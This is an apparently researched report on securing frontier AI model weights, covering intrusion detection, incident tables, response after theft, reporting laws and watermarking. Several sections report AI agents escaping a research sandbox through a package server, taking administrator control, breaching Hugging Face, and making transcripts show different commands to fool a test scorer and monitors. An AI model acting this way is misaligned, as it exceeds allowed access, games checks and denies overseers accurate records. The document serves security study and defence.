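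OpenAI's research environment had several of these difficulties. Its agents were cut off from the internet, but many tasks needed software packages, so OpenAI gave the agents access to an internal server that fetched and stored them. Traffic to the server was expected, and many jobs used the same login for it, which makes it harder to tell from a log which job did what. The agents used the server as a message board and later as a way out to the internet.

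Security tests also make intrusions harder to recognize, because an agent told to attack something will set off alarms even when it is behaving as intended. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entrances to see which are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, but agents had taken administrator control of the package server the day before.

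OpenAI had mostly monitored the models' reasoning when employees used coding agents, not during research jobs. To measure the models' full ability, it also tested them without the safeguards it applies to customers' requests. Both choices had a reason, but together they left some of the company's most dangerous experiments among its least supervised.

Allowing only approved programs, as in an SL5 enclave, would make research easier to monitor but less convenient. Giving each job its own login would inconvenience researchers much less.

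### The incidents on record

The table lists public incidents at AI companies, including intrusions by a lab's own agents. The delay is the time from the start of the intrusion until anyone at the affected company, or its monitoring software, first noticed a sign of it. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Incident | Start | First notice | Who noticed | Delay | What the intruder reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
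| Hacker in OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | — | At most a few months | Employees' discussions of the company's technology |
| Outsiders on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, through a contractor | April 2026 | — | — | — | Use of the model, without its weights |
| Anthropic's models during security tests | April 2026 | By July 2026 | — | At most about three months | Systems of three outside organisations |
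| OpenAI's agents on the internet | 26 May 2026 | Around the same day | An internal OpenAI team | Hardly any | Public websites, and Hugging Face through leaked user credentials |
| Access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme | June 2026 | — | — | — | The portal |
| OpenAI's agents in its package server | 26 June 2026 | 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | About a day | Administrator control of the server |
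| OpenAI's agents on the internet again | 8 July 2026 | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | 11.5 days | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own clusters |
| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July | Hugging Face's AI triage | At most 2.4 days | Administrator-level access, credentials, private code and five datasets |
| Fireworks AI, two breaches | October 2026 | — | — | — | Some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete models |

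In July 2024, the *New York Times* reported the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. The hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed their work but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public. Anthropic itself disclosed the breaches its models caused during testing, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The entries for Mythos, Medicare and Fireworks AI give only a month, which is too imprecise to measure detection speed.

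None of these is a confirmed theft of a frontier lab's weights. At least five of the nine entries involve a lab's own agents reaching into the internet or other organisations' systems. These agents were conspicuous. They took thousands of actions, and in early July they overloaded the package server until it failed. A spy would try hard to avoid attracting attention, so the delays in the table probably understate how long a careful human thief would go unnoticed.

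Companies also can't report intrusions they never noticed. If a lab suffered ten intrusions, noticed four within a few days and missed the other six, its public record would show a delay of a few days. Companies also choose which of the intrusions they notice to disclose, and the public learned of the 2023 intrusion from a newspaper more than a year after it happened. A short list of fast detections is therefore weak evidence that AI companies detect intrusions quickly.

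### OpenAI's early warnings

The entries about OpenAI's agents also show that noticing an intrusion quickly can achieve very little. On 26 May, agents found a way to reach the internet through the package server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. But the compromised server stayed in service for 40 days, until OpenAI took it offline on 5 July after the outage.

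Responders then found that an intruder had administrator control, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared login from new jobs. They started a rebuilt server early on 6 July and reported the software flaw to its maker. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached the internet again by a different method.

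Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The first alert came quickly, but the people in charge took weeks to understand what the agents were doing.

When a lab is slow to notice an intrusion by its own agents, it may already have trained the next model to behave the same way, a risk that ordinary intrusions don't carry. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at a security conference, reports that training of a new, highly persistent model began on 11 June. That model had access to the package server while earlier agents' messages were still on it. OpenAI's report confirms that the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had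 been trained while the board and the route to the internet were open. It also found that these models were sometimes rewarded during training for probing their surroundings, and that this probing became more common.

OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face intrusion largely by accident. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, without knowing whose it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. The alert of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's machines, and nothing connected it to Hugging Face at first. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the break-in.

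For 11.5 days, then, agents had a route out of OpenAI's research environment that nobody at the company noticed. A thief sending 1 megabyte per second would have moved 993 gigabytes in that time, and a whole one-terabyte model, uncompressed, by the end of the five-and-a-half-hour cut-off. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI doesn't report that the agents reached any weights, and moving data at that rate through the package server might have set off an alarm much sooner. Still, a thief could have used the same kind of gap.

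Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's machines, or OpenAI's own investigation. The dates on which OpenAI noticed the incidents therefore come from its own account, although it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Most of the account is probably right, because it reflects badly on OpenAI.

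OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim deserves caution because the company made the judgement after the fact, when it already knew the signs of the incident, and gave no figure for false alarms. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and nobody acted on the one of 27 June. OpenAI now expects the people on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also building tools that would stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

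A monitor also needs records that the intruder can't alter. METR reported that agents trying to fool a test's automatic scorer had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. It found successful small-scale examples in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different records, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, and neither document resolves the difference. A lab would be safer recording commands outside the machine that the agent controls.

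### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face noticed the same agents sooner than OpenAI did. By OpenAI's timeline, the agents first obtained internal information from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. They were therefore inside for about 58 hours, roughly three quarters of them at the weekend. The often-quoted figure of four and a half days, from 9 July to 13 July, includes the agents' earlier activity elsewhere.

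Hugging Face credits the detection to language models, which its software used to sort security alerts, and to the connection between several signals. According to noze's summary of the company's longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), several security tools produced signals, but nobody raised their priority and the signals were not connected while the attack was under way. Both accounts could be true if the software made the connection only towards the end. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

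The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. noze attributes much of the speed to ordinary mistakes, including a shared account with far too many permissions. A response on Monday morning was too late to prevent any of this. At 1 megabyte per second, an attacker could send about 209 gigabytes in 58 hours, which is a fifth of a one-terabyte model but more than three copies of the same model compressed 16-fold. At a lab with a loose cap on outbound data, a similar delay would let an attacker finish copying the weights before anyone responded.

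The agents took little compared with what they could reach. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed to hold test problems and solutions. OpenAI's report also lists four private code repositories, along with credentials for cloud services, the internal messaging system and the company's private network. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts. The agents were trying to pass a test, so how little they took is weak evidence of what a thief would have done with the same access.

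Cutting off the intruders was not enough, since any stolen credential might have let them back in. According to the course page for *SEC536*, from the security training company SANS, Hugging Face contained the attack before it heard from OpenAI and rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

### When the investigator's tools refuse

To find out which credentials the agents had taken, Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 logged events. Its staff first sent the logs to commercial models from leading AI companies. The models refused because the logs were full of attack commands and the safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, and Fortune (2026) also identified them as Anthropic's.

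Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own hardware. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company during the investigation. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

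The refusals are a drawback of the filters, but Hugging Face was careful not to argue for removing them, since a filter that accepted anyone's claim to be an investigator would also accept an attacker's. A more selective option is to approve certain security teams in advance. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reported that OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models.

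A frontier lab is less exposed to this problem because it can run its own models without the filters. But the first to see signs of an intrusion might be a supplier, such as a data centre operator, a contractor with access to a restricted model or a small company that hosts models for others. Few of these suppliers can run a capable model on their own machines, so they would have to ask the lab for help. That takes time, and the attacker may already be sending the stolen weights out.

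## What can a lab do once its weights have been stolen?

If nobody stops the transfer in time, the lab has to limit what other people do with the copy. This is much harder than dealing with misuse of its own service, where it can change or switch off the servers that run the model.

### Emergency measures for a model the lab still controls

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a four-stage plan for when a model proves dangerous after its release. The researchers, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapted it from NIST's guidance on computer security incidents. The lab first prepares by working out what could go wrong, which warning signs should trigger action and who may order it. It then monitors how people use the model. When a warning sign appears, staff confirm it, restrict the model, and tell customers and the authorities. To recover,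 they repair the model, decide whether to restore it and look for the cause.

A lab can't restrict a stolen copy of its model the way it restricts the one it hosts. It can restrict a hosted model in five ways: block particular users, cap the number of requests, remove features or filter answers, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. If somebody uses the hosted model to design a pathogen, the lab can close the account at once, then retrain the model so that it won't help the next person. None of this affects a thief who runs his own copy, because the request limits, the filters and the retrained version exist only on the lab's servers. Shutting the model down would cut off the lab's customers and leave the stolen copy running.

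O'Brien and colleagues' framework covers only models whose developer or another upstream company controls access, and they call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for models with public weights. They therefore mainly advise developers to keep control of access and to be careful with partners who hold the weights.

The planning is still useful after a theft, even though the restrictions aren't. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at night, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader on duty consults the playbook and shuts the model down without waiting for permission. During a theft, a lab also needs someone awake who is allowed to cut the data centre's outgoing connection, although this interrupts the service for paying customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest writing exceptions into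 service contracts, so that uptime guarantees don't push a lab to restore a dangerous model too soon.

### Working out what left

After a theft, the lab needs to know which model the thief took, how much of the file left and whether the thief can use it. Traffic records are of limited help in working out how much left, because the thief may have compressed the file. If 65 gigabytes of unexplained data left a server holding a one-terabyte model, that could be 6.5% of the file at full size or a complete copy compressed 16-fold. Investigators can look for the extra computing work that compression requires, but Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can leave fainter traces by compressing and sending the file in small pieces.

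An incomplete copy of the weights is probably worth much less than a complete one. Brown and colleagues assume this in their model of a theft, but they didn't test it, and a thief might be able to fill small gaps with further training. A lab that finds 95% of the file was stolen should probably plan as if the thief has all of it.

The lab may be better off if the thief copied an encrypted file from storage. The copy is useless without the key, so the lab has to find out whether the thief also took the key. If not, the lab can encrypt its own copy with a new key and destroy the old one, which makes the stolen file permanently unreadable. It has to do this before the intruder, who may still be inside its systems, finds the old key.

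### Ending the intruder's access

Investigators often watch an intruder quietly for a while, because removing him from one machine warns him to hide on the others. If weights are still being copied out, waiting lets him take more of them. A lab can instead block large outgoing transfers immediately, then take a few hours to map his logins and back doors before closing them all at the same time. He may notice the block, but by then he can no longer send much.

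Removing the intruder is worthwhile even if he has already copied all the weights, because he may be waiting for the next model or looking for training data and algorithmic secrets that would help him build a successor. The lab has to replace every credential he could have read and rebuild the machines he controlled, as Hugging Face did after the July intrusion. Before deleting anything, it should copy the logs to a place he can't reach, since they may be the only evidence of what he took.

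### What the law requires a lab to report

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to report any "critical safety incident". Theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in a database of AI laws. The governor signed the law on 29 September 2025 and the state's attorney general enforces it, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

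New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as first signed in December 2025, listed theft or escape of model weights as an incident in itself, according to the National Law Review. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it brought some key definitions into line with California's. The text published by the New York State Senate replaces the earlier article entirely. A theft of weights now counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, as in California.

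The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives detailed guidance on how to comply (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). As published in July 2025, the code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
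|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from determining or reasonably believing that an incident occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
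| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Five days after the lab becomes aware | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary, for companies that signed it |

The New York row's details on what starts the 72 hours and on the 24-hour rule come from PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a summary of the bill.

Suppose a lab discovers on 1 March 2027 that a thief has copied its best model. California's and New York's rules on stolen weights don't apply yet, because nobody has been hurt. If the lab has signed the EU code and sells the model in Europe, it must report the theft to the AI Office by 6 March. If somebody uses the stolen copy to poison people in June and the lab finds out in July, it has 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York. But it may never find out, because it can't see what anyone does with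 the copy.

California's 24-hour rule doesn't obviously help. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, but under the clause on weights, a theft that has not yet hurt anyone isn't a critical safety incident. If the lab's own model stole the weights, another clause might apply even if nobody has been hurt. That clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

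The narrow trigger spares state offices reports they can't act on and keeps details of a lab's weaknesses out of another database. But it fits poorly with the purpose of reporting. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that governments need to hear of critical incidents in time to intervene before they escalate into catastrophes. An office that learns of a theft only after an injury has missed the best chance to intervene.

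The required incident reports also contain little information. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, New York requires four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California requires the same four. Neither state requires the lab to report whether the thief's copy is complete or whether the intruder still has access.

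### Warning others voluntarily

These laws don't stop a lab from telling law enforcement and intelligence agencies on the first day. Agencies may recognise the intruder's methods from other cases. A government can also break into the thief's machine and delete the file, which a company can't lawfully do, but deleting it helps only if the government finds every copy.

Cloud companies and other partners need an early warning because the intruder may have come through them or may still be using their systems. Rival labs need one too. In another invented case from O'Brien and colleagues, the weights of one company's best model leak, and people use it to write prompts that defeat the filters on a second company's more capable model, which soon gives out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. The second company withdraws its model, gets hold of the leaked one, trains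 its detection systems against it, and restores service only after testing. A day's notice from the first company would have let the second start sooner.

A lab may hesitate to report a theft because doing so would reveal an embarrassing failure to competitors, and its lawyers may worry about liability and competition law. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a dedicated body like the information-sharing centres through which banks and energy companies exchange warnings, with rules on who sees what and legal protection for reports made in good faith. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already coordinates some of the leading companies, but the agenda finds gaps in its membership and in the operational detail they share.

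It is harder for the lab to decide whether to tell the public. An announcement lets defenders prepare, but criminals also learn from it that there is a model to buy.

### Reducing the harm

Which measures work depends on who has the weights. A criminal usually has to rent hardware, while a strong state owns data centres. The thief may keep the model secret, or it may end up online for anyone to download. The table gives rough judgements.

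| Measure | Criminal who rents hardware | State that owns hardware and keeps the model secret | Anyone, after a public leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early patching | Useful | Useful | Useful, mostly if it starts before the leak |
| Watermark or fingerprint | Useful if he sells access or passes the file on | Little use | Can show where the copy came from |
| Takedowns | Only where he posts the file | No use | Slow casual downloading |
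| Cloud checks and chip controls | Raise his costs, but may miss one server | May limit scale | May limit large-scale use |
| Sanctions | Discourage others from dealing with him | Make the next theft more costly | Little use |

Patching software flaws early works best because it doesn't depend on finding the thief. The lab still has a copy of the model, so it can test what the thief will be able to do with it. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the lab can use it to search common programs and report what it finds to the makers of those programs. It can also give trusted defenders access to the model, which is faster than only reporting flaws but riskier, because each new group of users is another way for attackers to get in, as happened with Mythos Preview.

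This works much less well outside computer security. Nobody can immunize people against a new pathogen in a few weeks. A lab could still tell health agencies and DNA synthesis companies which kinds of design the model can produce, so they know what to screen for.

### Tracing a stolen copy

A watermark is a signature hidden in the weights. Brown and colleagues encode details of each copy the lab makes, such as the date and server, in 128 bits and add error-correcting bits. They embed all these bits by making tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer, in directions that further training is less likely to disturb. This takes a tenth of a second on a single Nvidia chip. If each server's copy has its own watermark and a stolen model turns up later, the lab can tell which server it came from and roughly when it left. This helps with both the investigation and any lawsuit.

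In their test, the full message survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. They report that under 3% of the bits were wrong, but the error-correcting code they name can repair only about seven errors in 511 bits, or 1.4%, so the true rate was presumably lower. They didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark. A thief with two differently marked copies could compare them to see which weights differ. Ordinary compression might also damage the mark. In their own experiments, repairing a heavily compressed model took a billion tokens of training, about 800 times as many as in the watermark test.

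The lab needs the weights to read this kind of watermark. If a criminal only sells answers from a stolen model, the lab needs a fingerprint, which is a pattern in the model's behaviour. For example, it can train the model to give odd replies to a few secret prompts, then buy access to the suspect service and try those prompts. A match is strong evidence that the service uses the lab's model or something derived from it. It doesn't prove that the weights were stolen, because a rival that distilled the model through its public interface might get the same replies. Neither method works if the thief never gives anyone else access to the model or its answers.

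After a Mistral model leaked in January 2024, the company's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer was responsible and that the copy carried a watermark.

### Takedowns

Once a model is public, the lab can ask websites to remove it. After LLaMA leaked in March 2023, Meta used a copyright notice to get a download tool removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. But the weights were already circulating over BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central copy to delete.

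A takedown can still reduce the number of people who have the model, since many would give up if a search didn't find it quickly, but it does little against somebody determined. Its legal basis is also uncertain, because courts may decide that nobody holds a copyright in numbers a machine learned. A lab may also have a trade secret claim against the thief, but the weights lose much of that protection once everyone can download them.

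### Denying computing power

Governments could require cloud companies to check who their customers are and what they run. O'Brien and colleagues discuss computing power as a second point of oversight in an appendix. These checks might stop a criminal who wants to serve thousands of customers, but they are unlikely to stop one who wants the model only for his own use.

Nvidia's H200, a 2024 AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. A standard server with eight of them has about 1.1 terabytes, enough to run a one-terabyte model whose weights have been rounded to take up half the space. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. A cloud company that examined only its largest customers would miss a thief renting one such server.

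To recognise a stolen model, a cloud company would have to inspect the programs and data that all its customers load, which many of them would refuse to allow. Checking files against a list of forbidden ones wouldn't work, since changing one weight produces a different file. Confidential computing also prevents inspection, because it hides customers' work from the cloud company's own administrators. Labs want to use it to protect weights on rented machines, but a thief could use it to hide stolen ones.

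Export controls on chips affect states, and they limit how many copies of a stolen model a state can run more than whether it can run one. That limit matters if the danger comes from scale, such as thousands of AI agents doing research day and night, but much less if a small team uses the model to plan one attack.

### Sanctions

Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, the president is supposed to sanction foreigners who take part in significant thefts of American trade secrets. Sanctions can freeze a company's assets and scare away its banks and suppliers, so they might stop a foreign company from building a business on a stolen model. They would be less useful against an intelligence service that uses the model in secret, because it has no such business to lose.

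Sanctions may do more to prevent the next theft. *AI Security Priorities* calls for a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging important AI assets. Deterrence depends on thieves expecting to be detected and identified, so it needs good logs and reliable tracing.

### Changing the lab's own plans

A lab that withheld a model from the public for safety reasons has to reconsider after a theft. The thief now has the model without the safeguards, so keeping it from defenders may do more harm than good. The thief can also practise attacks on the stolen copy, where nobody sees the failures, then use the successful ones against the lab's hosted version. The lab should test that version again as if attackers knew it completely and tighten its filters, and the restrictions in the 2023 framework become useful again at this stage.

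O'Brien and colleagues recommend reviewing what caused the incident and why earlier planning missed it. They suggest bringing in auditors or even competitors. After a theft, the lab should also delay loading its next model onto the same systems until it knows how the intruder got in.

### Playbooks and exercises

*AI Security Priorities* notes that existing incident response frameworks largely don't cover model theft, and that there is no clear way to detect it, identify the thief or repair the damage. It proposes standard playbooks for labs, for companies that use their models and for regulators, to be tested in exercises before wide adoption. Some exercises would simulate a model theft to find gaps in the plans and settle who may order disruptive steps. The paper also recommends a shared collection of real incidents for testing the playbooks.

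The agenda gives examples of what a lab might do, such as retraining the model, isolating servers, cancelling access, freezing further training, returning to an earlier version and restricting agents. All of these act on the lab's own systems, so the agenda has the same gap as the 2023 framework. A playbook for theft would need different entries, such as contact details for the team that can freeze a cloud account, the order in which to warn software makers, and the evidence that would justify telling a rival.

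According to a December 2024 essay in Tech Policy Press, the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents. But a theft that hurts nobody doesn't count as a critical safety incident, so a lab can comply without describing how it would respond to one.

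Outsiders can't easily tell which labs have a working plan. SB 53 lets companies leave out details to protect their security, and it exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. This secrecy is reasonable, since a thief could use a published plan to anticipate a lab's response. A lab could still publish less sensitive facts, such as how often it rehearses a theft, who takes part and whether outsiders judged the result. Governments could do the same for their own exercises.

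### Is it worth planning for a total loss?

If a state copies a model, keeps it secret, runs it on its own chips and uses it for research, the lab could do little beyond patching software, which would protect some of the state's targets. In that case, the objection that a response comes too late is nearly right. The thief already has a complete, working copy, and the people who write the response playbook could have been fixing the vulnerability the thief used.

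Other thefts leave more time because intruders often send stolen data to a rented server or cloud account first, to hide where they are. OpenAI's agents kept stolen credentials in an outside account in July 2026. If the lab's records show the destination, the hosting company can freeze that server or account. The lab has little time once the thief has the whole file, because at one gigabit per second he could move a one-terabyte model onward in just over two hours, and a copy compressed 16-fold in about eight minutes. If the lab caps outgoing data at 1 megabyte per second, the compressed copy takes 17 hours to arrive, and the hosting company may be able to seize it while it is still incomplete.

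If the intruder used a flaw in software that several labs run, the lab can warn the others, and a few days' notice can give them time to fix it before he attacks them.

Patching takes weeks. Suppose a stolen model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and the software makers can fix 50 a day. If the lab notices the theft at once and the thief needs ten days to get the model running, half of the flaws will be fixed before he can use it. If the lab learns of the theft only from his first attack, all of them will still be open. Real defenders would do worse, because people take time to install fixes.

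The earlier model of theft can include this by multiplying the chance of a theft by the harm it causes:

*p* × (1 − *d*) × harm

If the chance of theft is 12%, a response plan that reduces the harm by a tenth lowers expected harm as much as cutting that chance to 10.8%. In the earlier example, ten points of prevention cut it to 6%, so a lab that had to choose would choose prevention. But a playbook and two exercises a year take some staff time, while stronger prevention may require new buildings and chips. Nobody has measured how much harm a plan would avoid, so how much to do beyond the playbook and exercises is a matter of judgement.

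A lab has to do much of the work before the theft. It can't add a watermark to a stolen copy, recover logs it never kept, or reach an agreement with a cloud company within eight minutes.

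## Has hardening crowded out detection, response and recovery at the labs?

The public evidence that hardening has crowded out other security work at frontier labs is weak. Labs don't seem to publish their security budgets by function, so outsiders can't tell whether money spent on hardening would otherwise have gone to detection. Their disclosures suggest that the labs with the most detailed hardening also have the most detailed monitoring. Nearly all labs show a gap in planning for what to do after weights are stolen, and competition with hardening is only one possible reason.

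Crowding out means that one kind of security work reduces the money, staff, attention or perceived need for another. If hardening has crowded out detection at a lab, the lab would have had better detection had it hardened less. Strong hardening and weak detection aren't enough to show this, because the lab may have started with hardening and not got to the rest yet.

### How crowding out could happen

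The simplest way hardening could crowd out detection, response and recovery is through a fixed budget. If the security department gets the same sum every year, a dollar spent on shielded server racks can't pay somebody to watch alerts. But a company that spends billions on computing can enlarge its security budget if its leaders want to, so a large hardening project may get its own money. The budget is a tighter limit at a small company that hosts models for others.

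More funding doesn't immediately produce more experienced security engineers. In late 2023 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that the industry had too few qualified security engineers and that AI security experts didn't exist yet. Anthropic then had about 300 employees, and his small team handled everything from data to physical security. He also predicted that within a year or two companies would go from installing patches monthly to installing them daily. Hardening would then take more of the same people's time. For example, if 10 engineers on a team of 40 handle patches, and daily patching needs 20, the number left for other work falls from 30 to 20.

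Hardening and detection require skills that overlap only partly. Someone who designs memory isolation for chips wouldn't otherwise be monitoring alerts. The two efforts probably compete most for the few engineers who know a lab's research clusters well, because building a weight enclave and designing a useful alarm both require that knowledge.

Managers' attention is also limited. Clinton said he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the weights file, and that it got more attention and security resources than anything else at Anthropic. This shows that the company concentrated on one asset, but not that it preferred prevention, since checking who has read the weights also protects them. The lab's other secrets may be more likely to suffer from that focus. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to training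 methods and lists 44 ways such secrets can leak, including casual conversations and conference talks. According to the paper, a lab might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth security level and its methods at only the second.

Audits could push labs towards whatever is easy to show. An auditor can quickly confirm that staff use multifactor login, but needs a staged attack to find out whether the night shift would recognise a spy. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of AI companies, but warn that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to examine the whole company, with automated monitoring between the deeper reviews, and they want findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them stop holding. Such an audit would reveal more about a detection team than a yearly checklist does.

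SOC 2, an audit report that American business customers often request from software suppliers, covers monitoring, incident response and recovery. But a company can satisfy it with a written plan and records of how it handled ordinary incidents, and SOC 2 has no section on what to do after somebody copies a model's weights.

Finally, a lab's belief in its defences could keep it from planning for theft. Planning for a stolen model means accepting that prevention may fail, and some security practitioners expect companies to refuse to do so. A board that has just approved an expensive isolated network may not welcome a plan for what to do if the weights leak. Lawyers may worry that a court would treat the plan as proof that the lab knew its defences were inadequate. Conversely, a lab with a polished plan for theft could feel less need to prevent one.

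Labs do admit some weaknesses. Anthropic said in 2025 that its safeguards didn't cover the most patient attackers, and OpenAI published an account of how its own agents escaped containment. But it is easier for a lab to admit that an intruder may get in than that the weights may get out. Admitting the risk of intrusion leads to better monitoring, which a lab knows how to buy, while admitting the risk of losing the weights means planning for a situation it can hardly control. If reluctance to believe the weights may get out is what holds labs back, recovery planning should suffer much more than detection, and their public documents roughly fit that pattern.

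### Work that serves both purposes

Much security work both hardens a lab and helps it detect or respond to breaches. With a list of every place it stores copies of the weights, a lab knows what to lock and what to watch. Giving each research job its own login limits what a thief can do with a stolen one and lets investigators see which job did what. Anthropic's limit on outgoing data also serves both purposes.

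The SL5 draft contains more examples. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to run only signed programs, and pair this with continuous checks of each chip's state, recorded in tamper-evident logs. The lab would also keep samples of the incoming malicious data it catches and pass the telltale signs to its security operations staff. It would record which detector version screened which data, so that it could rescreen the data when detectors improve.

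Where such overlaps are large, spending on hardening raises the return on detection and makes crowding out less likely. But isolation can also make detection more expensive. A lab with an air-gapped network can't send its logs to an outside monitoring firm or use a detection service hosted on the internet. It needs its own tools and analysts inside, and the analysts have to pass the same vetting as everyone else there.

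### When detection adds value, according to economists

*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005) examines whether a firm benefits from adding detection to its other defences. It models a firm and a potential hacker who respond to each other. The hacker gains from breaking in and is penalised if caught. The firm can investigate activity by hand, at a cost, and can also buy a system that flags suspicious cases.

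They found that the system helps only if its detection rate is above a threshold, which depends on what the hacker stands to gain and lose. Below that threshold, the system can leave the firm worse off by encouraging hackers. Above it, the firm benefits more from deterring hackers than from catching them.

This model fits state spies badly. An intelligence officer in another country wants the weights very much and has little to fear from an alarm, so deterrence will be weak. Under the model, monitoring would therefore have to be extremely accurate to be worth buying against him. But the model leaves out monitoring's main benefit to a lab, which is the chance to cut the connection before the whole file has left.

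A later paper by Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Cavusoglu, *Configuration of and Interaction Between Information Security Technologies* (2009), finds that a firm that would gain from either a firewall or a detection system alone can lose by installing both with their default settings. With the best settings the conflict disappears, and the two may then reinforce or partly replace each other. The best firewall settings are also more permissive when there is a detection system behind the firewall. So a firm that loosens its firewall after buying detection may be behaving sensibly, though an outsider who saw only the firewall could mistake this for neglect.

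*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2009) models an attacker who repeatedly targets the weakest point and a defender who isn't sure in advance which point that is. It can be rational for the defender to spend little at first, see where attacks succeed, and fix those places. That works for payment card fraud, where each loss is small and the next attack is much like the last. It works badly for model weights because the first successful theft may be the one that matters. A lab can still learn from intrusions that fall short of theft, which is a good reason to detect them.

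Hardening can also reduce the need for detection. Suppose a theft would cost $5 billion, and a $100 million monitoring programme would raise the chance of cutting off an intruder by ten percentage points. If half of attack campaigns get in, the programme lowers the chance of theft by five points, which is worth $250 million. If hardening cuts that share to one in ten, the programme is worth only $50 million, and the lab would be right to drop it.

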